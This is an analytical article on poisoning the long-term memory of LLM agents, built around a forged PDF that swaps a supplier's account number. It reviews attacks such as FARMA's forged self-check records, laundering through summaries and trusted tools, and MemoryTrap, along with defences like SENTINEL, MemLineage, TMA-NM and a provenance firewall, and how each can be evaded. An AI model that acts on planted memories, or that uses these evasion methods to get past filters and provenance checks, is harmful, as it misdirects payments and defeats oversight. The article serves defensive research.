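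The benchmark has 3,240 test cases and was run on two agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using the open model GPT-OSS-120B. In this table, "uses it" is the share of saved entries that influenced the agent in a later session.

| False content | OpenClaw saves it | OpenClaw uses it | HERMES saves it | HERMES uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
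| Command that waits for the user to agree to something | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Claim repeated until a summary keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
| Plausible fact or policy | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| Invented record of a past success | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Extra step in a reusable procedure | No such feature | No such feature | 58.3% | 61.7% |

Multiplying the two rates gives the chance that an attack works from start to finish. For a plausible fact such as the one in the Halden PDF, the chance is about 0.5% on OpenClaw and 27% on HERMES. Averaged over all content types, it is about 5% and 43%.

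The agents used the same model, so the difference comes from how they handle memory. HERMES saves more freely and puts its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, while OpenClaw reads its memory only when it searches it. HERMES's approach helps with long tasks but also makes it easier to poison. In some tests, the researchers pasted the hostile text into the prompt and labeled it as external, so the rates could differ when a tool delivers it.

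Newer models also save false content. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) used documents, web pages and code repositories to plant invented facts about the user. These facts can stay unused until a later conversation makes them relevant. GPT-5.5 saved up to 99.8% of them and Kimi-K2.6 up to 95%. These are maximum rates for saving the facts and don't measure harm.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) followed the effects of a single poisoned tool result through sequences of 3 to 60 tasks. They tested GPT-5.6 Luna with five memory systems, including Mem0, and found all five susceptible, though to very different degrees. When a second model rewrote the hostile text to suit each memory system, attack success rose by roughly 2% to 31%.

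They also distinguish persistence, where the agent retrieves the original false entry, from propagation, where a later session writes the false content into new entries. If the accounts assistant pays 9920 and saves a note about the payment, the note becomes a second source for the wrong number.

Not every published attack would work on a real memory system. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) notes that an earlier attack, Zombie Agents, relies on the agent storing the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that removes duplicates would prevent that.

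### Promotional links and Claude Code

Microsoft reviewed 60 days of links in email traffic and found companies using "Summarize with AI" buttons with prompts that try to plant memories in real users' assistants. Every case involved a legitimate business, including one security vendor. Ready-made software for building such buttons is freely available, and its makers advertise it as a way to get cited in AI answers.

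Microsoft observed these attempts in real use but reports no actual harm from them. Their effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and some behaviours previously reported in Microsoft's own Copilot no longer occurred. Microsoft demonstrates a successfully planted memory using a fictional website. Its examples of harm, such as an executive who signs a large contract on biased advice, are hypothetical.

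The buttons would also defeat a user's digital signature. Clicking one opens the assistant with a prompt already filled in, which arrives as the user's message. A device that signed all its user's messages would therefore sign this one too.

MemoryTrap, the attack on Claude Code's memory, was only a demonstration. According to Cisco, whose researchers found it, the attack starts when the user asks the agent to set up a software project and approves installing its packages. An installation script then overwrites the agent's memory files for every project and changes the settings to keep the memory feature on. Claude Code loaded the first 200 lines of a memory file into its system prompt. In the test, the poisoned agent advised storing a secret key directly in the source code and gave no security warning.

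Anthropic removed user memories from the system prompt in version 2.1.50, which gives them less authority over the model. It did not treat the script's access to the files as a flaw, and told Cisco that programs running under the user's account may change memories and that users are responsible for checking what they install.

MemoryTrap is closer to directly editing files on disk than to poisoning through the agent's own writes, because the script, not the agent, edited the memory.

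### Comparing memories with each other

A poisoned memory can look harmless on its own. *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a rule to put urgent-looking emails first, which is usually sensible but would also put an urgent-looking phishing email first. The system therefore judges a memory by the reasoning it leads to.

For each request, A-MemGuard retrieves *K* related memories and has the model reason from each one separately. It reduces each line of reasoning to a short chain of steps, ρᵢ, and scores how far that chain departs from the others:

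*s*ᵢ = *S*(ρᵢ, {ρ₁, …, ρ_K})

If *s*ᵢ is above a threshold, the system discards memory *i*. It also saves the rejected reasoning as a lesson and compares the agent's later plans with it. Wei and colleagues report that this cut attack success by more than 95% in their main tests, and by more than 60% for indirect attacks in which the agent learns from its own mistakes.

The method assumes that most of the related memories are genuine. If three memories lead to 4471 and one to 9920, the system should reject 9920. But it might do the same after a real change of bank, when the one memory that differs is correct. It might also reject genuine memories if an attacker adds enough false ones to outnumber them.

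### False memories of the agent's own reasoning

*Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) describes FARMA, an attack that exploits this weakness by planting false records of checks the agent supposedly carried out. For the accounts assistant, such a record might state that the assistant had already confirmed Halden's new bank details, so that it doesn't confirm them again. The entries contain no instruction to skip anything, so a keyword filter passes them.

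The attacker begins with three forged records and then adds ten more, each citing the earlier ones as precedent. The forged records come to dominate what the agent retrieves, and A-MemGuard treats them as the consensus.

The FARMA attack requires permission to write to the memory, for example through a compromised plugin. The attacker labels the forged entries as the agent's own verified work. If each program signed its entries with its own key, the plugin could not pass off its entries as the agent's. But if the application tagged everything its plugins submitted, the forged entries would get valid tags.

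The researchers' defence, SENTINEL, checks entries before the application saves them. This table shows FARMA's success rates, with A-MemGuard in the mode that doesn't use a language model as a judge.

| Agent | Model | No defence | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering | GPT-4o mini | 52% | 46% | 6% |
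| Shopping | GPT-4o mini | 48% | 38% | 0% |

A-MemGuard also failed every time on health records with a language model as the judge. The health agent only chooses whether to validate data when importing it, and nothing in its prompt contradicts the forged records. The other two agents also receive search results or product listings, which compete with the false memories. Karamchandani and colleagues suspect that agents approving financial transactions would be as vulnerable as the health agent.

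Removing the last of SENTINEL's five layers raised FARMA's success rate from 0% to 100%, while removing any other layer left it at 0%. The last layer gives each entry that looks like reasoning a score from 0 to 1 on five signals.

| Signal | What raises it |
|---|---|
| *s*₁, origin | An entry from an outside or unknown source reads like the agent's internal reasoning |
| *s*₂, self-reference | The entry cites more earlier runs than the store contains |
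| *s*₃, phrasing | The entry contains at least three stock phrases typical of forged logs |
| *s*₄, plausibility | The entry claims a perfect record over many runs |
| *s*₅, structure | The entry opens with a formula typical of forged logs |

The total is

*F* = 0.2 (*s*₁ + *s*₂ + *s*₃ + *s*₄ + *s*₅)

and SENTINEL rejects the entry if *F* is above 0.5. The signals must therefore add up to more than 2.5, so two alone are never enough. A FARMA entry avoids *s*₁ by posing as the agent's own work, but the other four can still bring it to 0.8.

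SENTINEL rejected none of 326 harmless entries. The researchers wrote or selected 26 of these by hand and captured the other 300 from the three agents. With a sample this size, the true false-alarm rate could still be about 1%. Likewise, none of the 50 attacks on the health agent succeeded, but the true success rate could be up to 7%.

A bigger problem is that the researchers derived the list of stock phrases from FARMA's own templates, so the results show that SENTINEL detects the attack it was built for. When they tested a version of FARMA designed with knowledge of the rules, which paraphrased its entries, SENTINEL gave no significant protection. The sentence "Halden's account number is now 9920" would not trigger any of the five signals.

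### What a filter can and cannot see

Unlike cryptography, content filters need no keys, so they can examine text from strangers, and a developer can put one in front of an existing store. They work best when hostile text has recognisable features. Microsoft, for example, suggests searching links to AI assistants for words such as "remember" and "trusted source", which would find many of the promotional prompts.

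Dash and colleagues tested four filters designed for prompt injection on their memory attacks.

| Filter | Catches attacks with recognisable signs | Catches harmless-looking attacks | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 51.7% | 18.3% | 0.3% |
| DataFilter | 28.9% | 10.7% | 53.3% |
| CommandSans | 68.3% | 28.3% | 45.0% |
| PromptArmor | 84.4% | 42.5% | 1.0% |

PromptArmor, which uses a large language model, did best. Suppose the accounts assistant reads 10,000 documents a year and ten of them contain harmless-looking false content. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, PromptArmor would catch about four of the ten and raise about 100 false alarms. Adapting PromptArmor didn't help. Retraining PIGuard on memory attacks raised its detection of harmless-looking attacks to 46.7%, but also its false-alarm rate to 5.3%.

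A filter can do much better if its prompt describes the specific attack. Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o check for MINJA with a prompt about swapped patient data, and it flagged 131 of 135 malicious questions on MIMIC-III. The same prompt caught none of the 135 malicious questions on the shopping agent. A general prompt about any risk caught 53 of those, but it flagged 34 of 50 harmless questions on MIMIC-III.

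Other filters look for odd wording. One common kind measures perplexity, which is how unlikely a text is according to a language model's probabilities. This can expose the strange strings that some automated attacks produce. *MemPoison* (2026) reports an attack that still works against perplexity filters, paraphrasing the text before use, and memory systems that save only selected facts.

Risk scores can make a filter look more precise than it is. Sunil and colleagues had a model rate each candidate memory from 0 to 1, with extra checks on any code in it. With GPT-4o mini, the system rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, so the memory stayed empty. With Gemini 2.0 Flash, it accepted 82 of 151 candidates and gave each a perfect score of 1, but 54 of the 82 were malicious. Filtering by score again at retrieval would not have removed them, because the genuine entries had the same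 score.

Delayed attacks are hard to detect because the text does no visible harm when the agent saves it. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that planting the memory looks like a normal write and using it looks like a normal read, so no single session contains evidence of both. Yang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which filters admitted records that became harmful only later, or only in combination with others. *MemLineage* (2026) argues that once a model has summarised a hostile document in its own words, the content no longer distinguishes the summary from a harmless one.

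Some detectors use more than the text. *MemShield*, by Deshmukh and Das, uses metadata about batches of entries to find coordinated attacks, such as several accounts planting memories together. A single false memory from a PDF would probably leave no such pattern.

In the Halden thread, a filter that reads only the sentence cannot determine whether "Halden's account number is 4471" or "Halden's account number is 9920" is correct, because both are equally harmless as sentences. Sunil and colleagues suggest checking such changes against a protected reference database. The accounts company could also phone Halden on a number it already had before saving new bank details.

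Dash and colleagues recommend narrow rules about what an agent may save. The accounts application could block the storage of any account number that came from a document, which would keep out 9920 without anyone judging whether it was true. To apply that rule, the application needs a record of where the number came from, even after Mem0's model has rewritten the sentence.

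## Can a record of origin stop untrusted memories from triggering actions?

When the application saves the memory that gives Halden's account number as 9920, it can also record that the number came from a PDF. It can then let the assistant read the memory and mention it to the user, but not use it to decide where to send money. The same rule could cover messages to outsiders and changes to settings.

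Kenneth Biba described this idea in a 1977 MITRE report, *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems*, which gives every program and every piece of data an integrity level. Under the best known of his three policies, a program may not read data below its own level or write data above it. An accounts assistant under this policy couldn't open the PDF. A less strict policy lets a program read anything, but lowers the program's level to that of the lowest-integrity data it has read, and everything it writes afterwards gets the lower level too. An assistant that handles outside documents all day would soon produce only low-integrity memories.

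Purdue University's *Integrity*, a lecture on Biba's report, explains that integrity always requires some trust in the writer, because a program can introduce bad data without reading any. Secrecy doesn't have this problem, since a program can't leak a secret it has never read. In an agent's memory, the writer is often a language model, which may turn "the PDF says" into a plain statement of fact. Several systems from 2026 try to preserve the integrity level through that rewriting.

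### Following a memory back to its source

*MemLineage*, from May 2026, describes software for LangGraph agents that records which earlier memories each new memory came from. Every memory has one of four labels: 0 for trusted, 1 for derived from trusted memories, 2 for derived from untrusted ones, and 3 for external.

When the application stores the text of the PDF, the entry gets label 3. The entry also contains the writer's identity, a hash of the original document, a hash of the prompt at the time of writing and a list of the entries it derives from. Each principal signs what it writes with its own key. The signature covers the label, so nobody can change a 3 to a 0 without the key. The software then adds the entry to a Merkle log.

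Next, the assistant retrieves the PDF entry and writes a new memory, "Halden's account number is now 9920". It signs this memory with its own key, and the signature is valid. The warning comes from a link back to the PDF entry, weighted from 0 to 1 by how much that entry contributed.

MemLineage has three ways of choosing the weight. The simplest assigns a weight of 1 to every entry in the model's context when it wrote. Another asks a second model to judge each entry's influence. The last reads the attention values inside the agent's own model, which requires access to that model's parameters. MemLineage's developers have not yet measured how well this last method works.

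The links determine the new memory's label. For a memory *c*, its parents *p*, the link weights *w* and a threshold τ, the rule is

trust(*c*) = max over *p* of **1**[*w*(*p*, *c*) > τ] · trust(*p*)

The term **1**[…] equals 1 if the weight is above the threshold and 0 otherwise. Larger labels mean less trust, so a memory takes the worst label among its strongly linked parents. With a weight of 1 and a threshold of 0.5, the memory about 9920 gets 1 × 3 = 3. A later summary of that memory also gets 3, and so does a summary of that summary. The formula passes a low-trust label down any chain in which every link is above the threshold, however many sessions the chain spans.

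When the invoice arrives, the software verifies each retrieved memory's signature and its place in the log, then wraps the text in markers that show its label. If the model outputs a payment request, ordinary code searches for the labelled memories that mention the recipient or the amount. The code blocks the payment if the account number depends on an untrusted memory. The assistant can still use the untrusted memory to answer a question such as "What do we know about Halden?", because answering involves no payment.

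The check tests each argument of the payment separately, which avoids the main problem with Biba's gentler policy. In 13 scripted tasks that mixed trusted and untrusted material, a rule that treated the whole context as untrusted blocked every legitimate action. Checking each argument blocked all 13 of the attacker's values and allowed 9 of the legitimate actions.

Some of those 9 went ahead because the software can also repair a payment. If a trusted bill gives 4471 and an untrusted note gives 9920, it can replace 9920 with 4471 and continue. But if Halden really has changed banks, the repair sends the money to the old account. For a change of bank details, the accounts company would do better to choose the software's option to ask the user.

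### From scripted attacks to live models

*MemLineage* compares the full system with signatures and a log alone on three kinds of attack.

| Attack | How the false memory arrives | Signatures and log only | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelled on AgentPoison | A writer without a registered key adds it | Blocked | Blocked |
| Modelled on MemoryGraft | It comes through a normal write and gets a valid signature | Succeeds | Blocked |
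| Laundering | The agent summarises a hostile document in its own words | Succeeds | Blocked |

The comparison used a script as the agent instead of a language model, and each cell in the table reports a fixed sequence of events that always ends the same way. The table is therefore good evidence that the rules work as their designers intended and that a signature alone can't stop a false memory from a genuine writer, but it doesn't measure how often the system would stop a real attacker.

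A small test with live models is closer to the Halden case. In one session the agent summarised an outside vendor's document, and in the next it saw only the summary. Without a defence, GPT-5.3 Codex carried out the attacker's action in 5 of 20 trials, and GPT-5.4 mini in 2 of 10. With MemLineage, neither model did so, but with so few trials the attack's true success rate could still be as high as 16% for the first model and 28% for the second. A third model, GPT-5.2, did not carry out the action even without a defence.

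The developers also tested the action check in AgentDojo, a public benchmark in which agents use tools such as a bank account while an attacker plants instructions in the data. They ran six combinations of a banking task and an attack. Only one of the six attacks succeeded without a defence in the ordinary setup, which left little to measure, so they told the agent to treat workflow records in tool output as trusted instructions. All six attacks then succeeded both with no defence and with signatures alone, and none succeeded with MemLineage.

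That result comes from an agent that its developers had deliberately made easy to fool. AgentDojo has no memory that lasts between sessions, and it tests the check before the payment but not the trail of links. The trusted bill details came from the benchmark's answer key, whereas a real company would have to get them from its bank or invoicing system.

The test does show that a defence can block an attack without helping the agent finish the user's task. When the software only refused bad payments, the agent completed 2 of the 6 tasks, no more than without a defence. Removing the untrusted text and letting the model try again raised this to 4, but the model kept attempting the same payment, and the software had to block 31 calls. With the arguments repaired instead, the agent also completed 4 tasks, with 4 calls blocked and 4 repaired.

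The checks add little delay. Writing a memory takes about 0.2 milliseconds, and checking and labelling eight retrieved memories takes about 0.7. If a second model judges the links, though, every write also has to wait for that model.

### How the trail gets lost

The results in the table of scripted attacks use the simplest weights, which count every entry in the model's context fully. This method never loses track of where a memory came from, but it also marks a memory as untrusted if the assistant just had the PDF open while writing about something else. A judge model can avoid this by giving irrelevant entries a low weight, but it can also make mistakes, which matter more as the chain gets longer.

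Suppose the judge gives the first link 0.9 and becomes less confident at each rewriting, so that every weight is 0.7 times the one before:

*w*ₖ = 0.9 × 0.7ᵏ⁻¹

| Rewriting | Weight of the link | Threshold 0.10 | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 2 | 0.630 | Untrusted | Untrusted | Untrusted |
| 3 | 0.441 | Untrusted | Untrusted | Trusted |
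| 4 | 0.309 | Untrusted | Untrusted | Trusted |
| 5 | 0.216 | Untrusted | Trusted | Trusted |

With a threshold of 0.50, the PDF's claim about 9920 would count as trusted by the third rewriting. A developer who tested only one rewriting would wrongly conclude that this threshold is safe. Raising the threshold weakens the protection, because the software then ignores more links.

For chains of up to five rewritings, *MemLineage* recommends a threshold of at most 0.10, although any threshold below 0.216 would keep this trail. The developers tried 0.10 and 0.30 but nothing in between. A threshold of 0.10 would lose the trail at the eighth rewriting, when the weight falls from about 0.106 to 0.074. The figures 0.9 and 0.7 also come from a script. A real judge might lose confidence faster, slower or erratically, so a company would have to measure how its own judge behaves.

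The larger problem is the word "Trusted" in the table. When no link is above the threshold, the formula has nothing to take a maximum over, so MemLineage gives the memory label 0, the most trusted label. A memory whose origin the software can't establish therefore counts as trusted, and passes that label on to whatever the assistant later derives from it.

An attacker can try to keep an untrusted parent's weight below the threshold. In scripted tests, an untrusted parent with a weight of 0.20 escaped a threshold of 0.30 while trusted parents kept strong links. An attack also succeeded when the agent saved a memory without declaring any parent. A PDF could also escape the threshold if its text persuaded the judge to score it near zero. The developers reduce this risk by passing documents to the judge as quoted data, but they acknowledge that some risk remains.

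The software's handling of failures also appears contradictory. If the judge's service times out, the link gets a low weight, which the software's description presents as the safe response. But under the formula, a low weight makes the new memory more trusted, so a timeout could let the PDF's claim pass.

A strict mode reverses the default and refuses sensitive actions that rely on a memory without parents. Together with lower thresholds, it stopped all three ways of escaping in the scripted tests. It also blocked one of four harmless workflows, in which the user had saved an instruction directly and the agent later followed it. The permission to pay Halden up to 500 also came directly from the user and has no parents, so under strict mode the assistant would need fresh confirmation before relying on it.

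### Three ways to launder a memory

In June 2026 a competing design appeared that gives up on judging influence altogether. Louck (2026), in *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning*, argues that an attacker can manipulate both a memory's wording and its recorded ancestry, so neither should decide what the memory may authorise. Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can raise a memory's authority without consent from the user or a trusted source. In symbols, a defence *D* is malleable if some change *f* available to the attacker gives

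*D*(*f*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*)

for some memory *x*, where the authority levels run from untrusted, through the agent's own notes, to trusted.

Louck describes three such changes, any of which could happen to Halden. The assistant may summarise the PDF, so that 9920 looks like the assistant's own note. A trusted tool may repeat the number, for instance if the assistant sends the PDF's text to the company's document converter and stores the result. Or the attacker may send several documents that all give 9920, so that they seem to confirm one another.

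The proposed system, TMA-NM, sets a memory's authority when the application saves it, based on the channel it came through. Messages from the user and results from approved tools can support actions. The agent's own notes may inform an answer, and outside documents cannot support any action. A note based on an outside document counts as untrusted regardless of its wording. A tool's output counts as trusted only if the tool is on an approved list and all its inputs were trusted. The converter's copy of the PDF would therefore stay untrusted.

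Before a payment, the software works through these steps:

1. Take the value that matters, here the account number, and look for untrusted memories that suggested it. If there are none, allow the payment.
2. Count the independent trusted sources that confirm the number. If there are at least two, allow the payment.
3. Look for a fresh approval from the user for this exact payment. If there is one, mark it as used and allow the payment.
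4. Otherwise refuse.

Three forged PDFs don't help at the second step because none of them is a trusted source. The company's supplier register and a confirmation from the bank would be enough. The user's approval specifies the tool, account number and amount, and works only once, so an attacker can't get approval for account 4471 and use it for account 9920.

Few small companies will have two independent sources for a supplier's new bank details, so the user will often have to decide. Louck recognises this drawback but has no data on how often it would arise. Approval also helps only if the user checks the details, and someone who has seen the same PDF may well approve 9920 without phoning Halden.

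### What the three theorems cover

Louck supports the design with three theorems, checked by a program that explores every state a small model can reach. The model has three memory slots, at most two sessions, and a requirement of two trusted sources.

- A defence that decides by a memory's content, or by a link that the attacker can change, is unsafe. The program found the counterexample: save untrusted text, paraphrase it, act on it.
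- Fixing the origin at the time of writing is necessary. With that step switched off, the program again found an unsafe state.
- Fixing the origin and requiring two trusted sources or a fresh approval is sufficient. The program found no violation in any of the 3,270 states it could reach.

The modeled memory store has only three slots, so Louck also proves that no single step can lead from a safe state to an unsafe one. The program verified this for the small model, and Louck extends it by a handwritten argument to any number of memories and sessions.

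The third theorem is less surprising than it sounds because the model allows an action under the same condition that defines safety, as Louck notes in the proof. The program adds the result that the model has no other route to an action. It assumes the labels are correct and doesn't cover the difficulty of working out which memory a real language model got a number from.

### Eight models, and a disputed opponent

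Louck then tested five kinds of defence on eight models from six companies, including GPT-5 Chat, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Most of the models date from 2025. This table shows how often the attacker's action went through.

| Defence | Direct attack | Laundering, average | What the defence relies on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 68% | Nothing |
| Content score | 0% | 68% | Whether the memory looks harmless |
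| Lineage, modelled on MemLineage | 0% | 47% | A link to an untrusted ancestor |
| Single-session tracking | 84% | 68% | The assumption that stored memory is clean |
| TMA-NM | 0% | 0% | The channel of arrival |

TMA-NM stopped all 192 attempts on each laundering route, which puts its true failure rate on each below about 2%. It allowed every legitimate action that had enough support. When Mem0 rewrote the memories, attacks across six models succeeded in half of 96 episodes without TMA-NM and in none with it. In both conditions, 95 of 96 legitimate actions went ahead. This is useful evidence because people use Mem0, and its rewriting might detach a label from its memory. The labels survived because TMA-NM keeps them in its own record and doesn't read them back from Mem0's text.

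The rule about two trusted sources is meant to let genuine outside information through. Removing it left the attack rate at zero but cut the share of completed tasks from 96% to 77%.

Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 74% of the time through summaries, 68% through trusted tools and 61% through false corroboration. The average of 74, 68 and 0 is 47, which is the percentage that succeeded with the lineage defence. The defence therefore stopped every case of false corroboration but gave no protection on the other two routes.

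In Louck's test, summarising a memory removes its link, and the lineage defence then treats the summary as trusted, although Louck says the defence had perfect links. MemLineage in its simplest mode would keep the link, because it takes the link from the list of memories it has just retrieved, and rewording the text doesn't change that list. The laundering attack in MemLineage's own comparison is a summary of this kind, and the system blocked it. So 74% isn't a fair estimate for that mode. The first theorem doesn't apply to it either, as long as the attacker can't influence the list.

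The result reflects MemLineage's other weaknesses more fairly. If a judge model scores the link too low, the system trusts the summary. The link may also be missing from the start, for example if the assistant opens the PDF from an email and writes a memory about it without first storing the PDF as an entry. The software for LangGraph takes parents from retrieved memories, so it might find none in this case.

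For tools, Louck's objection seems stronger. A stricter version of the lineage defence, which refuses anything of unclear origin, cut attacks through summaries from 78% to 0% on three models but left attacks through trusted tools at 74%. MemLineage warns that hostile input can influence a trusted tool's output, and it counts anything that arrives indirectly from outside as external. But it doesn't explain how the software would track a number through a tool, whereas TMA-NM has an explicit rule for this. Nobody has yet compared the two systems using their own code.

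### When the channel has the wrong label

All of TMA-NM's guarantees rest on an assumption that Louck states explicitly: the application knows which channel a text came through and whether to trust that channel. This is reasonable for a signed response from a bank's server, but less so for the user's messages, because people paste text from other sources. If the user copies 9920 from the PDF into the chat, the application attributes the number to the user. The "Summarize with AI" buttons that Microsoft found exploit the same weakness.

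The assistant can also cause this. TMA-NM restricts actions but not ordinary answers, so the assistant may tell the user that Halden's account is now 9920, perhaps with a note about the source. If the user replies "Then pay it to 9920", the application receives a new instruction from a trusted channel. The user might want that, but the only check has been the user's reading of the note.

Trusted tools can also fail. Louck used three models to test what happens when an attacker controls some of the sources that corroborate an untrusted number.

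| Sources under the attacker's control | Sources required | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| One | Two | 0% |
| Two, independent | Two | 67% |
| Two that share an owner or data source, counted separately | Two | 67% |
| Two that share an owner or data source, counted as one | Two | 0% |
| Two, independent | Three | 0% |

The most practical finding comes from comparing the third and fourth rows. A supplier register and an invoicing system that both copy from the same spreadsheet are one source, and a company can count them correctly only if it knows they share that spreadsheet.

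But the test covers only numbers that began in an untrusted memory. If someone changes 4471 to 9920 inside the supplier register, the assistant reads 9920 from an approved tool. The first step finds no untrusted memory behind the number, so it allows the payment without requiring a second source. Louck presents the two-source rule as a limit on the damage from a single compromised channel, but as the steps stand, that limit doesn't apply to a false value that starts in the trusted channel. A company could fix this by requiring a second source for every new account number, whatever its label.

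Finally, the software must work out where a number in a payment came from. It can read 9920 exactly from the payment call, but it can't see which text the model used. One of Louck's supporting studies looked for matching text. An attacker could defeat that by saying in one document that the new account begins with 99 and in another that it ends with 20, leaving the model to combine them. Louck lists such cases as unsolved.

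### Matching authority to risk

The Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, from July 2026, takes up this matching problem more directly. Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, attach authority to each claim within a memory, so that one note can contain claims of different standing. Take the note "Halden: account 9920, limit 500". The limit came from the user and the number from a PDF. For a claim *q* in a memory *m*, based on observations *o*, the firewall requires

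auth(*q*, *m*) ≤ min { auth(*o*) : *o* supports *q* }

A claim can therefore have no more authority than its least trusted source. The user's permission doesn't give the account number next to it any more authority.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers record agents' behaviour, distinguishes what influenced an action from what supports it. A false memory can cause a payment without justifying it. MemLineage's link weights measure only influence, so its check on payment arguments has to test for support.

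The firewall ranks unknown and external sources lowest, followed by trusted tools and the user's history, then things the user has confirmed and the system itself. It then sets the minimum rank a source needs to trigger each type of action.

| Action | Minimum authority |
|---|---|
| Reading or searching | External |
| Opening a saved workflow or an account page | The user's history |
| Sending a message or deleting a file | The user's confirmation |
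| Buying or paying | The user's confirmation |
| Changing a password | The user's confirmation |

Ordinary code matches each argument of a proposed action to the memories that contain it. If several match, the code uses the trust level of the least trusted one. If it can't determine which memory is relevant, it includes all of them, and it treats a memory with no recorded source as unknown. Missing information therefore leads to a refusal, the opposite of MemLineage's default.

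For Halden this is stricter than TMA-NM, because even 4471, which the user typed, is only part of the user's history until the application records a confirmation for that account. The firewall requires a recorded click or approval, so the words "user-confirmed" inside a memory don't count.

Xu and colleagues had six small open models write memories from outside content. In their main tests, between 87% and 100% of the memories presented that content as the user's own history or as an established workflow. The rate of immediate harm was often much lower. With a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on tasks based on AgentDojo, only 8.3% of attacks succeeded, but 99.0% of the memories had lost their source. An agent can therefore appear to behave well while its store fills with memories whose outside origin has been lost.

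The largest test set had 629 attacks built from records of real AgentDojo runs. Every attack succeeded without a defence, 51.8% got past a content filter, and none got past the firewall, so the firewall's true failure rate on similar cases is probably below 0.5%. In tests with two small models, 97% to 100% of attacks succeeded when the text of the memories included their source but nothing checked it before the action.

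The zero result is partly due to the test's design. Only the legitimate actions had a recorded confirmation, so a program that reads the confirmation field correctly will separate them perfectly from the harmful ones. The experiments with damaged labels are therefore more informative.

| Change to the labels | Attacks that succeed | Confirmed actions that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100% |
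| 20% of sources missing | 0% | 81.4% |
| 10% of confirmations forged | 8.8% | 100% |
| 10% of risky actions marked as harmless | 11.2% | 100% |

The firewall becomes less convenient as more labels are missing and less secure as more are false, roughly in proportion to their number. It is about as reliable as the system that records confirmations and sorts actions by risk, so that system needs the kind of protection that a tamper-evident log gives a conversation.

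The firewall can also block a legitimate action when search fails to find its confirmation. When Xu and colleagues added 20 irrelevant memories and let the agent retrieve 10, it found the relevant confirmation only 79.4% of the time, and the firewall blocked the remaining actions. Retrieving 20 memories raised this rate to 99.0%. An application could avoid the problem by looking up confirmations by account number, as it could with payment rules.

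Xu and colleagues didn't compare the firewall with MemLineage or TMA-NM. Together, their results and Louck's are good evidence that an application can stop an untrusted memory from authorising a payment if it records the memory's source outside the model's text and checks that source in ordinary code. Neither study measured how well its system would work in a company where people paste, forward and retype things all day.

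### A mark hidden in the agent's choices

All of these systems depend on someone keeping the labels safe. *MEMMARK* (Zhang, Mao and colleagues, May 2026) is for an investigator who has only a copy of the memory store, after the logs have disappeared or the person holding the store has become a suspect. It hides a mark in the small decisions an agent makes when it updates its memory, such as which of several notes to update, which notes to link, or how to word a fact. The agent can often vary these choices without changing what the memory means.

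Say the model proposes three ways to record Halden's account number and gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The software lays them out on a ring of ten positions: 0 to 4 for the first wording, 5 to 7 for the second, and 8 and 9 for the third. It takes a position *x* that encodes part of the hidden mark and adds a shift *s* computed from a secret key and the context. If *x* = 6 and *s* = 9, then

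(6 + 9) mod 10 = 5

and the agent stores the second wording. Someone without the key sees an ordinary sentence, and since the shift looks random, each wording still appears as often as its probability says. Someone with the key can recompute *s* and work out that *x* was 6, 7 or 8. Many such choices together spell out a mark of 40 bits.

In tests on two memory systems, Zhang and colleagues recovered all 40 bits from an untouched store. With a wrong key, they recovered about 15%. Agents using marked memories kept an average of 99.6% of their score on questions about long conversations, but scores rose about 4% on one memory system and fell about 5% on the other.

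After records were deleted, the verifier could still read the mark in the remaining records and detect that some were missing. Editing damaged the mark more. On one of the two systems, the verifier recovered about 90% of the mark after light editing and 47% after heavy editing.

MemMark still needs some metadata. Each record contains the data for replaying the choice, and a signed summary covers each session. Changes to this data break the cryptographic commitments, so the investigator doesn't have to trust whoever holds the records. But someone who stripped the data from every record could leave nothing to replay.

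Zhang and colleagues also compare MemMark with signed metadata alone, from which they recovered none of the mark. This result is not very informative, because the signed version never contained a mark. Its signature could still have shown that the owner's key had signed the data. The hidden mark adds evidence that the same key guided the agent's choices, which could help a company show that a leaked or copied store came from its own assistant.

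The mark doesn't help the assistant decide whether to pay 9920. If the assistant learned the number from the forged PDF and chose its wording with the right key, the memory still carries a valid mark. Zhang and colleagues warn that a verified mark doesn't make a memory true or safe. The mark identifies the system that wrote the memory, whereas the origin labels record where the assistant got the number.

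## Can a stored memory be withdrawn once it is found to be false or must be erased?

Suppose the accounts company phones Halden in December and learns that 9920 was never its account. By then the assistant has saved "Halden's account number is now 9920", paid an invoice, saved a note about the payment, and combined its notes into a supplier profile:

`{"key": "halden-profile", "text": "Halden: account 9920, limit 500, last paid 320"}`

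An employee deletes the first memory, but the profile and the payment note still contain 9920. Searches still find both through their embeddings, so the next payment goes to the forger.

*Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, warns that a claim in a profile can stay active after the interaction it came from is gone. Another survey, *Always-On Agents* (2026), reports that most systems that "forget" only rank old memories lower, and that deleting a memory by hand leaves its summaries and embeddings in place. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) therefore defines deletion to include every message derived from the deleted content.

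Files on disk can hold further copies. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, found that Mem0's delete function writes the text of the deleted memory into its history database. They gave Mem0 six messages containing three secrets, then searched for the matching memories and deleted them. No active memory still mentioned a secret, but all three secrets remained in Mem0's files and would also be in backups of those files.

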